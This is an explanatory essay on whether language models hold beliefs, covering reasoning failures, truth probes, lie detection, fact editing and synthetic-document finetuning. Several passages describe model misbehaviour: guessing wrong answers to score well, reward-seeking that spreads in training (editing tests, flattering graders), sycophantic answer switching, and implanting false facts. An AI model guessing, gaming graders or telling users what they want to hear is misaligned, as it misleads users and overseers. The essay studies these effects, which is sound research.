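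The failure makes sense from the design stance, because a model that learns to predict the next word is trained to produce "Bob" after "Alice" but not "Alice" after "Bob". This explanation seems to have come after the discovery, but it suggests remedies for researchers to try. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists the reversal curse as a current problem and finds that the proposed remedies all expose the model to facts in both directions. The curse is also weaker in masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text.

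Whether a model can answer reversed questions depends on its training data as well as its training objective. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that even a one-layer network can overcome the reversal curse with a suitable choice of training data. In their experiment, a small pretrained model's success rate on reversed questions rose from nearly zero to 50%. These results contradict much earlier research, which, according to the paper, treated the curse as a fundamental limit of models that predict the next word.

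### Altered riddles

Some models made a mistake similar to GPT-4's with the cipher when they answered altered versions of the riddle about the surgeon's son. They gave the standard answer, that the surgeon was the boy's mother, even when the user stressed that the surgeon was a man. In both cases the right answer was less common in the training text than a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Because this familiar riddle has a fixed answer, a model could easily answer wrongly if the stated weights were changed slightly.

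If we assume that a model believes what it has just read, we won't expect it to name the dead mother as the surgeon. McCoy and colleagues' account leads us to expect errors of this kind. They published it in 2023, before the surgeon riddle became well known in 2024, but they didn't predict the error on that particular riddle.

A famous riddle isn't a good test of 2026 models. Once people have written about a model's mistake, later models may learn the correct answer from those discussions, just as earlier models learned the standard answer. On the design account, we should therefore expect well-known failures to disappear sooner than similar unpublicized ones. Testing whether a current model still has the weakness requires altering a familiar riddle in a new way.

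### Do these failures count against belief?

Grzankowski and colleagues think that people are too quick to conclude from such mistakes that models lack beliefs or can't reason. They agree that some failures are evidence of a lack of understanding. If a student does well on their own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we should doubt that the student understands arithmetic. But Grzankowski and colleagues also use the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (what someone knows) and performance (what they manage to do on a given occasion). People who are tired or distracted make mistakes about things they know.

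People also make predictable mistakes when they are paying attention, and nobody concludes from these mistakes that people have no beliefs. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Early or small language models often did the same. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that the surgeon riddle works in roughly this way, because a familiar question triggers an answer too quickly. They compare some of the facts that models invent to a well-known memory experiment, in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" and later confidently remember seeing "sleep".

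*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) provides some evidence that people and models tend to find the same questions hard. It compared people's accuracy on several hundred everyday reasoning questions with the margin by which 42 open models favored an answer. When a model's margin was one standard deviation higher, people's accuracy was about five percentage points higher. This figure hardly changed after controlling for how common the wording was. The result doesn't prove that people and models go wrong for the same reason.

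The reply is convincing for the riddles. For letter counting, Grzankowski and colleagues compare the models' difficulty to a limit on perception, but the spelling test suggests that the models often have the information they need. A closer comparison might be a person who has to say instantly how many times "e" occurs in "nevertheless". The reversal curse is harder to excuse. People can struggle to recall the line before a given line of a song, but someone who learns that Alice's husband is Bob can usually say who Bob's wife is.

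Even where the reply succeeds, it makes attributed beliefs less useful for prediction. Someone who calls a model's failure a lapse only after it happens can keep any attribution of belief, but hasn't told us when to expect the next failure. Dennett's procedure has the same limitation, since it lets us assume less rationality after a mistake without indicating where mistakes will occur. Knowledge of tokens and training text can help predict some mistakes, so someone who predicts a model's answers from its beliefs has good reason to use it.

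### When guessing pays

Language models sometimes make up answers instead of responding "I don't know." When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Someone who thought the model wanted to be honest would have expected it to decline.

Kalai and colleagues explain this in two stages. The first concerns training on existing text. They show that producing only valid statements is at least as hard, in a precise sense, as telling valid statements from errors:

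error rate in generated text ≳ 2 × error rate in classifying statements

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model trained only on that text should give wrong answers for at least about 20% of birthdays. Someone could make this prediction by counting facts in the text, without running the model.

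The second stage explains why later training doesn't remove the habit. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose that a test instead deducts *k* points for a wrong answer, and that a model has probability *p* of being right. The expected score from guessing is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

Guessing is better than "I don't know", which scores zero, if this is positive, or in other words if *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). When there is no penalty, *k* is zero and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. To make guessing pay only above a confidence of *t*, the test has to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for 75%, which doesn't fit their formula.)

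Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests may therefore train it to guess. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can answer only when the chance of being right justifies the risk.

This is a design-stance explanation, but it also uses the vocabulary of belief and desire. Kalai and colleagues calculate the best response from the test-taker's "beliefs" about the answer. Their account implies that we should attribute to the model a desire for a high score rather than a desire to be honest, because an honest model would not guess in some cases where this one does. The account is also compatible with a simpler explanation, that training has strengthened a habit of giving specific answers and the model doesn't weigh anything up.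 Lindsey and colleagues have traced part of the circuit behind invented answers, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on that finding.

The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and reports the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

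| Model | Share of missed questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A general account of how developers train language models can't explain a difference of this size, since it applies to all four. The figures fit the claim that guessing isn't inevitable and depends on what later training rewards. But predicting a new model's rate from the design stance would require knowing how its developer scored uncertain answers. Without that information, it is easier to test the model on a few hundred obscure questions, though the prediction is then based on its past behavior rather than its design.

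### Which traits spread in training

Reinforcement learning can also change what a model seems to be aiming at. Højmark and colleagues found that later checkpoints of o3 sided more with the grader, which a general theory of training might have predicted. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training will favor strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

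A simplified example illustrates why. Suppose 10% of a model's answers include reasoning about what the grader wants, and these answers succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training made answers more common in proportion to their success, the share with such reasoning would rise to 11.8% after one round and about half after 12. If each of the 12 rounds used a different environment, training would reinforce a trick that works in only one environment just once, but could reinforce reasoning about the grader in every round.

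*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes changes of this kind with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the level of a trait in one answer, *w* is how strongly training favors that answer, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection, which accounts for the whole rise of 1.8 points in the example. The second measures changes in the trait as it passes from one round to the next. The experiment tracked features in a model's activations during training on school mathematics problems, with the earlier layers fixed so that the second term was zero. The sign of a feature's correlation with reward at the start of training was associated with whether the feature became stronger or weaker, but not closely with how much it changed.

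In these equations, a trait can be anything a researcher can measure, such as a writing style or the strength of a feature, and it needn't involve a belief. A reward-seeking model, however, might edit the tests in one environment, flatter the reader in another and do honest work in a third. These actions have little in common except that the model takes each of them because it expects the grader to reward it. Similarly, the many movements Dennett's stockbroker could make form a group only if we think of them as ways of ordering shares. Researchers can use the framework to predict that reward-seeking will spread without assuming that models have goals in general, but they need the idea of a goal to specify what will spread.

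Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests that a vocabulary closer to how training works might serve researchers better. He proposes describing models in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a model that influence its actions and gain or lose influence through training. This would avoid treating the whole model as a single agent with one set of desires. But to predict whether a reward-seeking pattern will spread, a researcher still has to specify which computations count as reward-seeking, and for now the easiest way is to describe what they aim at.

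*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) was an early attempt to find the effect in another model. It applied Højmark and colleagues' method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the shift toward the grader. A poor training recipe could explain this. The result also doesn't refute the prediction about varied training, because testing that prediction would require comparing models trained on many environments with models trained on few.

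## Reading truth and falsehood from a model's activations

Experiments on a model's behavior and facts about its training can make it reasonable to say that the model believes something. But they don't show whether the model has an internal state that corresponds to the belief, as representationalists require. Researchers have looked for such a state, mainly with probes, by checking whether a model's activations differ when it processes true and false sentences.

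### How a linear probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers run a model on many sentences that they know to be true or false. They record its activations at one layer, usually at the end of each sentence. Each recording is a list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

*P*(true) = σ(*θ* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

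Here *θ* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant that sets the threshold between "true" and "false". The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare this to working out from a brain scan alone whether someone believes a claim.

Researchers often choose the weights by logistic regression, which adjusts them until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A simpler method subtracts the average activations for false sentences from the average for true ones. Suppose a model had only two activations per sentence. Two true sentences produce (3, 1) and (5, 3), with an average of (4, 2), and two false ones produce (1, 2) and (−1, 0), with an average of (0, 1). The difference is *θ* = (4, 1), and *b* = −9.5 puts the threshold halfway between the averages. A new sentence with activations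 (2.5, 2) then scores 4 × 2.5 + 1 × 2 − 9.5 = 2.5, which gives a 92% probability that it is true. One with activations (1, 3) scores −2.5, which gives 8%.

The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and sentences further along it get a higher probability. Researchers call a direction a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it.

A probe's accuracy means little until we know how well someone could do without the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore trains a second classifier on simple features of the input, such as which words and letter sequences it contains. Its score is the "floor". The probe's result can then be expressed as a share of the possible improvement over the floor:

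share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 80% and a perfect score is possible, a probe that gets 90% right has achieved half of the possible improvement.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In one of the best-known probing experiments, in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorized them all. Li's group trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

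The list of moves doesn't directly give a disc's current color. A player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them, so a disc may change color several times during a game.

Li's group needed nonlinear probes, which are themselves small neural networks, and a powerful probe may compute some of the information that researchers then credit to the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe was enough if they labeled the discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Garg's re-analysis shows how much the labels matter. The baseline here comes from a classifier that is given who placed each disc but ignores all flips.

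| Labels for the squares | Floor | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74% |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 81% | 99% |

The linear probe did worse with color labels than a classifier that ignored the flips, but achieved 92% of the possible improvement with the other labels. This makes sense given the model's task, because legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player to move, and the same calculation works for either color.

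Friedman and Duede take this as a warning to anyone looking for beliefs. Researchers choose the labels, which may not match the distinctions the model uses. "True" and "false" could be a poor choice, just as "black" and "white" were.

### Early truth probes and the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained one of the first truth classifiers in 2023. It could classify statements as true or false on a subject absent from its training data, which suggested that it had learned something more general than facts about particular subjects, such as capital cities.

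Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. It uses pairs of statements with opposite truth values and looks for a direction that separates the two members of each pair. It also requires their probabilities to add up to about 100%, so if one statement gets 90%, its opposite should get about 10%. The method is appealing because people can use it on questions whose answers they don't know. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so the two statements can still be used as a pair.

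Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that they failed in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's data included statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on some other negated sentences. The method of Burns and colleagues was also fragile. Levinstein and Herrmann think this is because many properties besides truth are coherent in the way the method requires. For example, if most Westerners believe a statement, most of them will disbelieve its negation.

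### A direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with simpler and more varied data. They wrote separate sets of statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and added negated versions of the first two sets. They studied three sizes of LLaMA-2, an open model now several generations old.

Marks and Tegmark first looked for where the model might store a statement's truth. They asked the 13-billion-parameter version to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false. They then copied in activations from a run in which the city was Toronto, one position and layer at a time, to see which copies pushed the answer toward "true". The activations that mattered were at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its final punctuation), and just before the answer. They concentrated on the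 group at the end of the statement, where the model could already have combined the city with the country.

The activations could instead have represented how probable the text was. Probability and truth have a correlation of 0.85 for plain statements about cities. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detected only probable text would therefore tend to get negated statements wrong.

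Garg's text-classifier floor is a further check on these results. A text classifier trained and tested on statements about numbers scores 97% to 99%, so a probe trained and tested on the same statements can hardly do better. The classifier can succeed just by learning that "ninety-four is larger than" usually begins a true statement. That wording doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, where the classifier trained on numbers gets 49%, no better than guessing, while the published probes get 97%. When the training data are statements about cities and their negations and the test data are negated translations, the text classifier gets 50% and the probes 96% to 99%.

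Marks and Tegmark also steered the model by changing its activations along the direction they had found. They could make it treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Directions from the difference between averages influenced the output more than those from logistic regression, although the two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well.

### Two directions instead of one

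The direction separating true statements from false ones was not always the same for different sets of statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction for their negations. The direction from false to true for statements that one number was larger than another was opposite to the direction for statements that one number was smaller. In the 70-billion-parameter model, these two directions were the same, which led Marks and Tegmark to suggest that larger models develop a more abstract representation of truth.

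Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that these models have two truth directions. One, *g*, is general. The other, *p*, is sensitive to polarity, meaning whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. The part of the activations that depends on truth is then roughly

*t* × *g* + *t* × *q* × *p*

where *t* is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and *q* is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. True affirmative sentences lie at *g* + *p* and false ones at the opposite point. True negated sentences lie at *g* − *p*.

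This explains why probes trained only on affirmative sentences failed. Such a probe learns the direction *g* + *p*. If *g* and *p* are equally long and at right angles, every negated sentence, true or false, scores zero on that direction, so the probe does no better than chance on negated sentences. Training on both kinds of sentence cancels out *p* and leaves *g*.

The formula also accounts for the angles. True and false affirmative sentences separate along *g* + *p*, and true and false negated ones along *g* − *p*. These two directions are nearly opposite when *p* is much longer than *g*, perpendicular when *g* and *p* are equally long, and nearly the same when *g* is much longer. Marks and Tegmark saw the directions change in this order from the early to the late layers of the 13-billion-parameter model.

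### Four criteria for a belief-like state

A truth direction might still be too unlike a belief to be called one. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their criteria to settle when the word "belief" is useful. They think the usual ways of measuring belief work badly for language models. An experimenter can learn which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by letting them pick one and win a dollar if it is true, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking instead at the model's activations, which researchers can read directly, for a tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output.

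| Criterion | What it requires | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs | A probe that does no better than chance on simple geography |
| Coherence | Related and reworded sentences get readings that fit together | Very different readings for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" |
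| Uniformity | One method of reading the state works across subjects | A direction that works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | The model relies on the state as it would on a belief | A state that researchers can reverse without affecting what the model does |

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell selected probes for accuracy, and Burns and colleagues selected them for coherence, but adding "not" to a statement could make either kind of probe fail.

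Accuracy is on the list because true beliefs are supposed to explain a model's success. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, which rules out claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", where people would most like to know what a model thinks. Uniformity would help here, because a method that works on every settled subject might also work on unsettled ones. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the uniformity criterion is partly practical. If a model kept track of truth in a different way for each subject, it would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them systematically.

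Use is the hardest criterion to test. Suppose someone tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, it seems to be using that state as we would use a belief. But the effect researchers should expect depends on the model's goal, because a model can use the same true belief to inform people or to deceive them, and its answers will differ.

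### Testing all four together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four criteria to language models of the same general type as ChatGPT. They trained linear probes on the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, and on the outputs of single attention heads. Their probes were "controlled", and controls in this kind of work generally guard against crediting the model with something the probe itself has learned.

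The models did well on three of the four criteria. In large models, activations differed strongly between true and false statements, which satisfies accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior, which is evidence of use. Training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects, and Mendozza and Søgaard count this in favor of uniformity.

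Coherence was only moderate when measured with calibrated probes, whose probabilities should match how often statements are true, and when probes were tested on datasets they weren't trained on. The earlier research suggests a reason for this weaker result. If the signal a probe reads depends partly on a sentence's subject or whether it is negated, the probe will give somewhat different readings for statements that should be either all true or all false. A probe can have this fault even if it is right about nearly all simple sentences.

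Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on some standard philosophical accounts, language models can have propositional attitudes such as beliefs. One of these accounts is minimal functionalism, which roughly says that a state is a belief if it plays enough of a belief's usual role. Someone who thinks that beliefs must be highly coherent could accept every result and still reject this conclusion.

Their evidence for uniformity also doesn't establish whether a probe would work on subjects it wasn't trained on, which is what Herrmann and Levinstein most wanted from that criterion. Suppose one activation in a model marked truth in geography and an unrelated one marked truth in chemistry. With those two activations as coordinates, a probe trained on geography would learn the direction (1, 0) and fail on chemistry. A probe trained on both subjects would learn something like (1, 1) and succeed on both,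 even though the model had no common marker for truth.

### New subjects

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues at Apple tested whether probes transfer to new subjects. They asked three small open models questions from seven datasets and trained probes to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Probes transferred fairly well among general knowledge datasets but mostly failed between general knowledge and biology or mathematics. Neither a single probe trained on six datasets nor any weighted combination of six separate probes, one for each dataset, worked well on the seventh.

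This doesn't directly contradict Marks and Tegmark, who used probes to classify statements they had written, whereas Azizian and colleagues used probes to detect whether the model had just made a mistake. A model that makes an error in a long calculation may represent the wrong answer as true, and a probe for what the model represents as true would then miss the error.

The title also claims more than the measurements show. Azizian and colleagues call directions nearly orthogonal (nearly at right angles) if their cosine similarity is below 0.5, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. In the 3,584 dimensions of their main model, two random directions would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

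Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found much better transfer on simple statements. They wrote true and false statements of five kinds:

- Definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- Empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- Logical, about what follows from what
- Fictional, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor
- Ethical, about whether an action was right

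Probes trained on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B for any one kind worked well on the other four. Ying and colleagues also explain why earlier comparisons of directions were confusing. The activations vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions out of 8,192, so most of the numbers in a probe's weights hardly affect its answers. When they counted the directions with more variation more heavily, the similarity of two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

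### Deliberate falsehoods

Much of the interest in truth probes comes from the hope of catching a model when it says something it represents as false. *Rift* (2026) tested a probe on 12 facts each from geography, science and history, using honest and lying answers from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A probe trained on lies about one subject perfectly separated lies from honest answers on the other two. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small. The lies also all had the same format, so the probe may have detected how the researchers got the model to lie rather than whether its answers were false.

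Ying and colleagues studied two less familiar kinds of lie. To collect sycophantic lies, which please the user, they asked Llama science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note in which the user claimed relevant expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, and favored a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a lie. For the second kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then breaks the user's expectations, so they counted true statements as lies.

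Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary statements did little better than chance on both. The probes ranked a randomly chosen honest case above a randomly chosen lie about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on the pretend-dishonest cases did worse than chance on ordinary statements, at about 28%. We might expect this if they had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

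A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on each of them, so at least one direction works for all of them. After removing the shared directions, Ying and colleagues found others that worked for one kind of statement and almost no other. They conclude that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from universal to highly specific. But the general probe's training data included examples of every kind of lie, and they warn that a broadly trained detector could still miss a new kind.

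Training a model as a chatbot seems to make its sycophancy harder to detect. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers before Llama-70B's chatbot training and 0.62 afterward. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) starts from the related idea that behaviors such as lying depend on the character a model has adopted, and that probes aimed at that character may transfer better.

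### Information the model doesn't use

Finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but we wouldn't say that the pond represents the word.

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that indicates how expert the audience is. A probe could read it, but changing the activations along it did not change the model's output as expected. Other directions in the same experiments did affect the output, so researchers have to test each direction separately.

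Steering is a good answer to this objection when it works. Marks and Tegmark's results, and those of Mendozza and Søgaard, show that at least some truth directions influence what models say. But the influence may be narrow. Labeling a sentence "true" or "false" on request is only one use of a belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody has comprehensive tests of the others.

Ying and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that the general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, useful for a probe but not used by the model itself. They gave Llama-8B 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along directions specific to one kind of statement raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small,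 and the researchers say that steering changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers.

If so, the direction that best meets the criterion of uniformity differs from the one that best meets the criterion of use. Herrmann and Levinstein require a single state to meet both criteria, so finding a general direction in one experiment and an influential direction in another doesn't show that a model has such a state.

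### True, widely believed or believed by someone else

Friedman and Duede object that a truth probe may be detecting some other property, such as whether experts widely believe a statement. Researchers have to train probes on uncontroversial facts, and for those the two properties almost always coincide. Steering can't distinguish them either, because if a model answered questions using a state that represented "experts believe this", reversing that state would change its answers in the same way.

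Research on how truth directions arise makes this worry more serious. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-layer model that developed a truth direction because distinguishing true statements from false ones helped it predict its training text. In that text, true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model would presumably represent a popular mistake as true if the mistake often appeared in otherwise reliable writing.

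For everyday predictions, it makes little difference whether a model represents what is true or what experts believe, because both lead to the same prediction about nearly every answer. The predictions differ where experts are wrong or divided, which matters to anyone who hopes to learn something from a model that people don't already know. Experiments that implant false facts in a model offer one way to separate what the model represents as true from what people believe.

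A probe can also find a belief without showing whose it is. Steele (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models distinguish what is true in a story from what a character thinks is true. In three open models, the same part of the activations held the answer, such as the color blue, whether the question was about the facts or the character's belief. A separate mechanism selected which of the two to answer with. When Steele moved the stored value from one case to the other, the answer shifted 87% to 95% of the way toward that value. A probe that read only the stored value could show that the model was representing "blue", but not whether it was representing this as a fact or as a character's mistake.

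### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede's other objection draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a statement and accepting it. Accepting a statement means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not you believe it. A defense lawyer may accept during a trial that her client is innocent. Her acceptance guides what she says in court, fits with the other things she says there and covers many subjects, so it could largely meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria.

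Steering doesn't answer this objection either, since changing what someone accepts also changes what they do. Philosophers distinguish the two states by saying that belief should respond to evidence and otherwise stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance may change with what is at stake. To test a probe for this difference, researchers would have to change the stakes while holding the evidence fixed. Friedman and Duede think designing suitable data would be a research project in itself. They add that some philosophers regard even human belief as fragmented, with a person believing different things in different contexts. On that view, probe readings that changed with context wouldn't rule out belief.

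The experiment on sycophancy shows how hard the test would be. When a user with a doctorate in mathematics favors answer A, the model has a reason to please the user, but it also has some evidence that A is correct. Ying and colleagues treat the model's first answer as its real belief and the second as a lie. If the model had instead changed its mind, a probe for its beliefs should have scored near chance, because there would have been no lie to detect.

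## Changing what a model takes to be true

A probe reads a state that a model already has. Researchers can also try to change that state, because attributing a belief to a model implies something about what it would do if the belief were different. A person who came to believe that cakes bake at 450°F would set the oven higher, defend the figure in an argument and expect bakery ovens to wear out sooner, but their beliefs about unrelated subjects, such as dolphins, would stay the same. Experiments that alter stored information can therefore test whether the new information behaves like a belief, and whether a network can gain one belief without disturbing the rest, as propositional modularity requires.

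### Editing a fact in the weights

The most direct method changes the weights that seem to hold a fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known version, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats part of a layer as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a matching key. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the steps for an edit that replaces the answer "France" with "England":

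1. Find the layer that matters by tracing which activations decide the answer.
2. Run the model on the subject of the sentence and record what enters that layer's memory. This list of numbers is the key, *k*.
3. Search for an output, *v*, that would make the model answer "England".
4. Add a matrix Δ to the layer's weights, *W*, so that the key produces the new value: (*W* + Δ)*k* ≈ *v*.

The added matrix is the product of one column of numbers and one row. In the simplest case it is

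Δ = (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k* · *k*)

This formula also gives the effect on other facts. A fact with key *j* receives a share (*j* · *k*)/(*k* · *k*) of the change, which is zero if the two keys don't overlap. In Ramsey and colleagues' Network A, "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each switch on eight inputs and share six, so editing the first in this way would change the second by three-quarters as much. Whether one fact can change alone therefore depends on how much the keys overlap, not on whether each fact has its own weights. ROME uses statistics about other subjects to limit these side effects. A later method, AlphaEdit, allows only changes that don't alter the model's responses to a large body of reference text.

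Meng's group found that ordinary training on a new fact always changed the target answer in the open model GPT-J, but made nearly 90% of its answers to neighboring prompts wrong. With the other methods they compared with ROME, the model either failed to apply the new fact to reworded questions or gave the new answer for unrelated subjects too.

A successful edit doesn't prove that the model stored the old fact in the place that was edited. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between where tracing locates facts and where editing works. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the simple form of the matrix that ROME adds to identify which layer someone has edited. The new fact is a separate item in the weights only because researchers added it as one, and facts learned in ordinary training may not be stored separately.

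### Training on documents from a false world

The main alternative is synthetic document finetuning, which Højmark and colleagues used to teach o3 about its grader. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well the method instills beliefs in *Believe It or Not*. For each false fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, and had a language model write and revise documents set in that world. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents (about 20 million tokens), mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

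Much smaller training runs can work. *Propensities Please* (2026) used two million tokens to implant one or two key facts. Its models answered none of the questions about those facts correctly before training and over 80% afterward.

Slocum and colleagues used 24 false facts of varying plausibility to compare this training with AlphaEdit and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible. They measured "belief depth" in three ways: whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represented the fact the way they represented real knowledge. The cutoff in the table is the date at which the model's original training text ends.

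| Type of fact | Number | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Models often used the fact but were more likely to give it up under scrutiny |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly withstood challenges, but the strictest probes detected it |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Mostly withstood challenges, and three of the five escaped the strictest probes |
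| Event after the cutoff | 5 | A 2024 uprising against Syria's President Assad failed | Escaped the strictest probes, though models often found these events plausible beforehand |

The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted success well, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Asking the model how plausible the fact was gave a weaker prediction. Larger models took on the facts at least as readily as smaller ones.

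### One false fact through all three measures

One of the egregious facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the trained model would use this fact in other contexts, Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks that depended on the fact but didn't mention it: writing code for a smart oven, writing safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimating a bakery's equipment budget. In one published example, the model used 450°F in its budget estimate.

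They also tested resistance by telling models that they had just learned something false, asking them to find the error in a passage, and having another model argue with them over four turns. They separately implanted the cake fact in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering. In one transcript, it recalled that 350°F was the common advice, reasoned for nearly 1,000 tokens and still chose 450°F. Across six facts, models switched between the implanted claim and the true one while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases.

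Overall, models were less likely to treat egregious facts as true when they had to criticize a passage that asserted them. A model that used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems could still identify the law as false when asked what was wrong with a text. Attributing a belief in the law to this model would correctly predict its physics answers but not its criticism.

For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on general knowledge. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified it as true and the real version as false. Most passed, but the most egregious did worse. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and left 20 other subjects alone. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. Including true implanted facts made it harder for a probe to succeed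 just by recognizing synthetic documents. Only implanted falsehoods about plausible events escaped detection, so a fact like the cake temperature can guide a model's answers and still differ internally from real knowledge.

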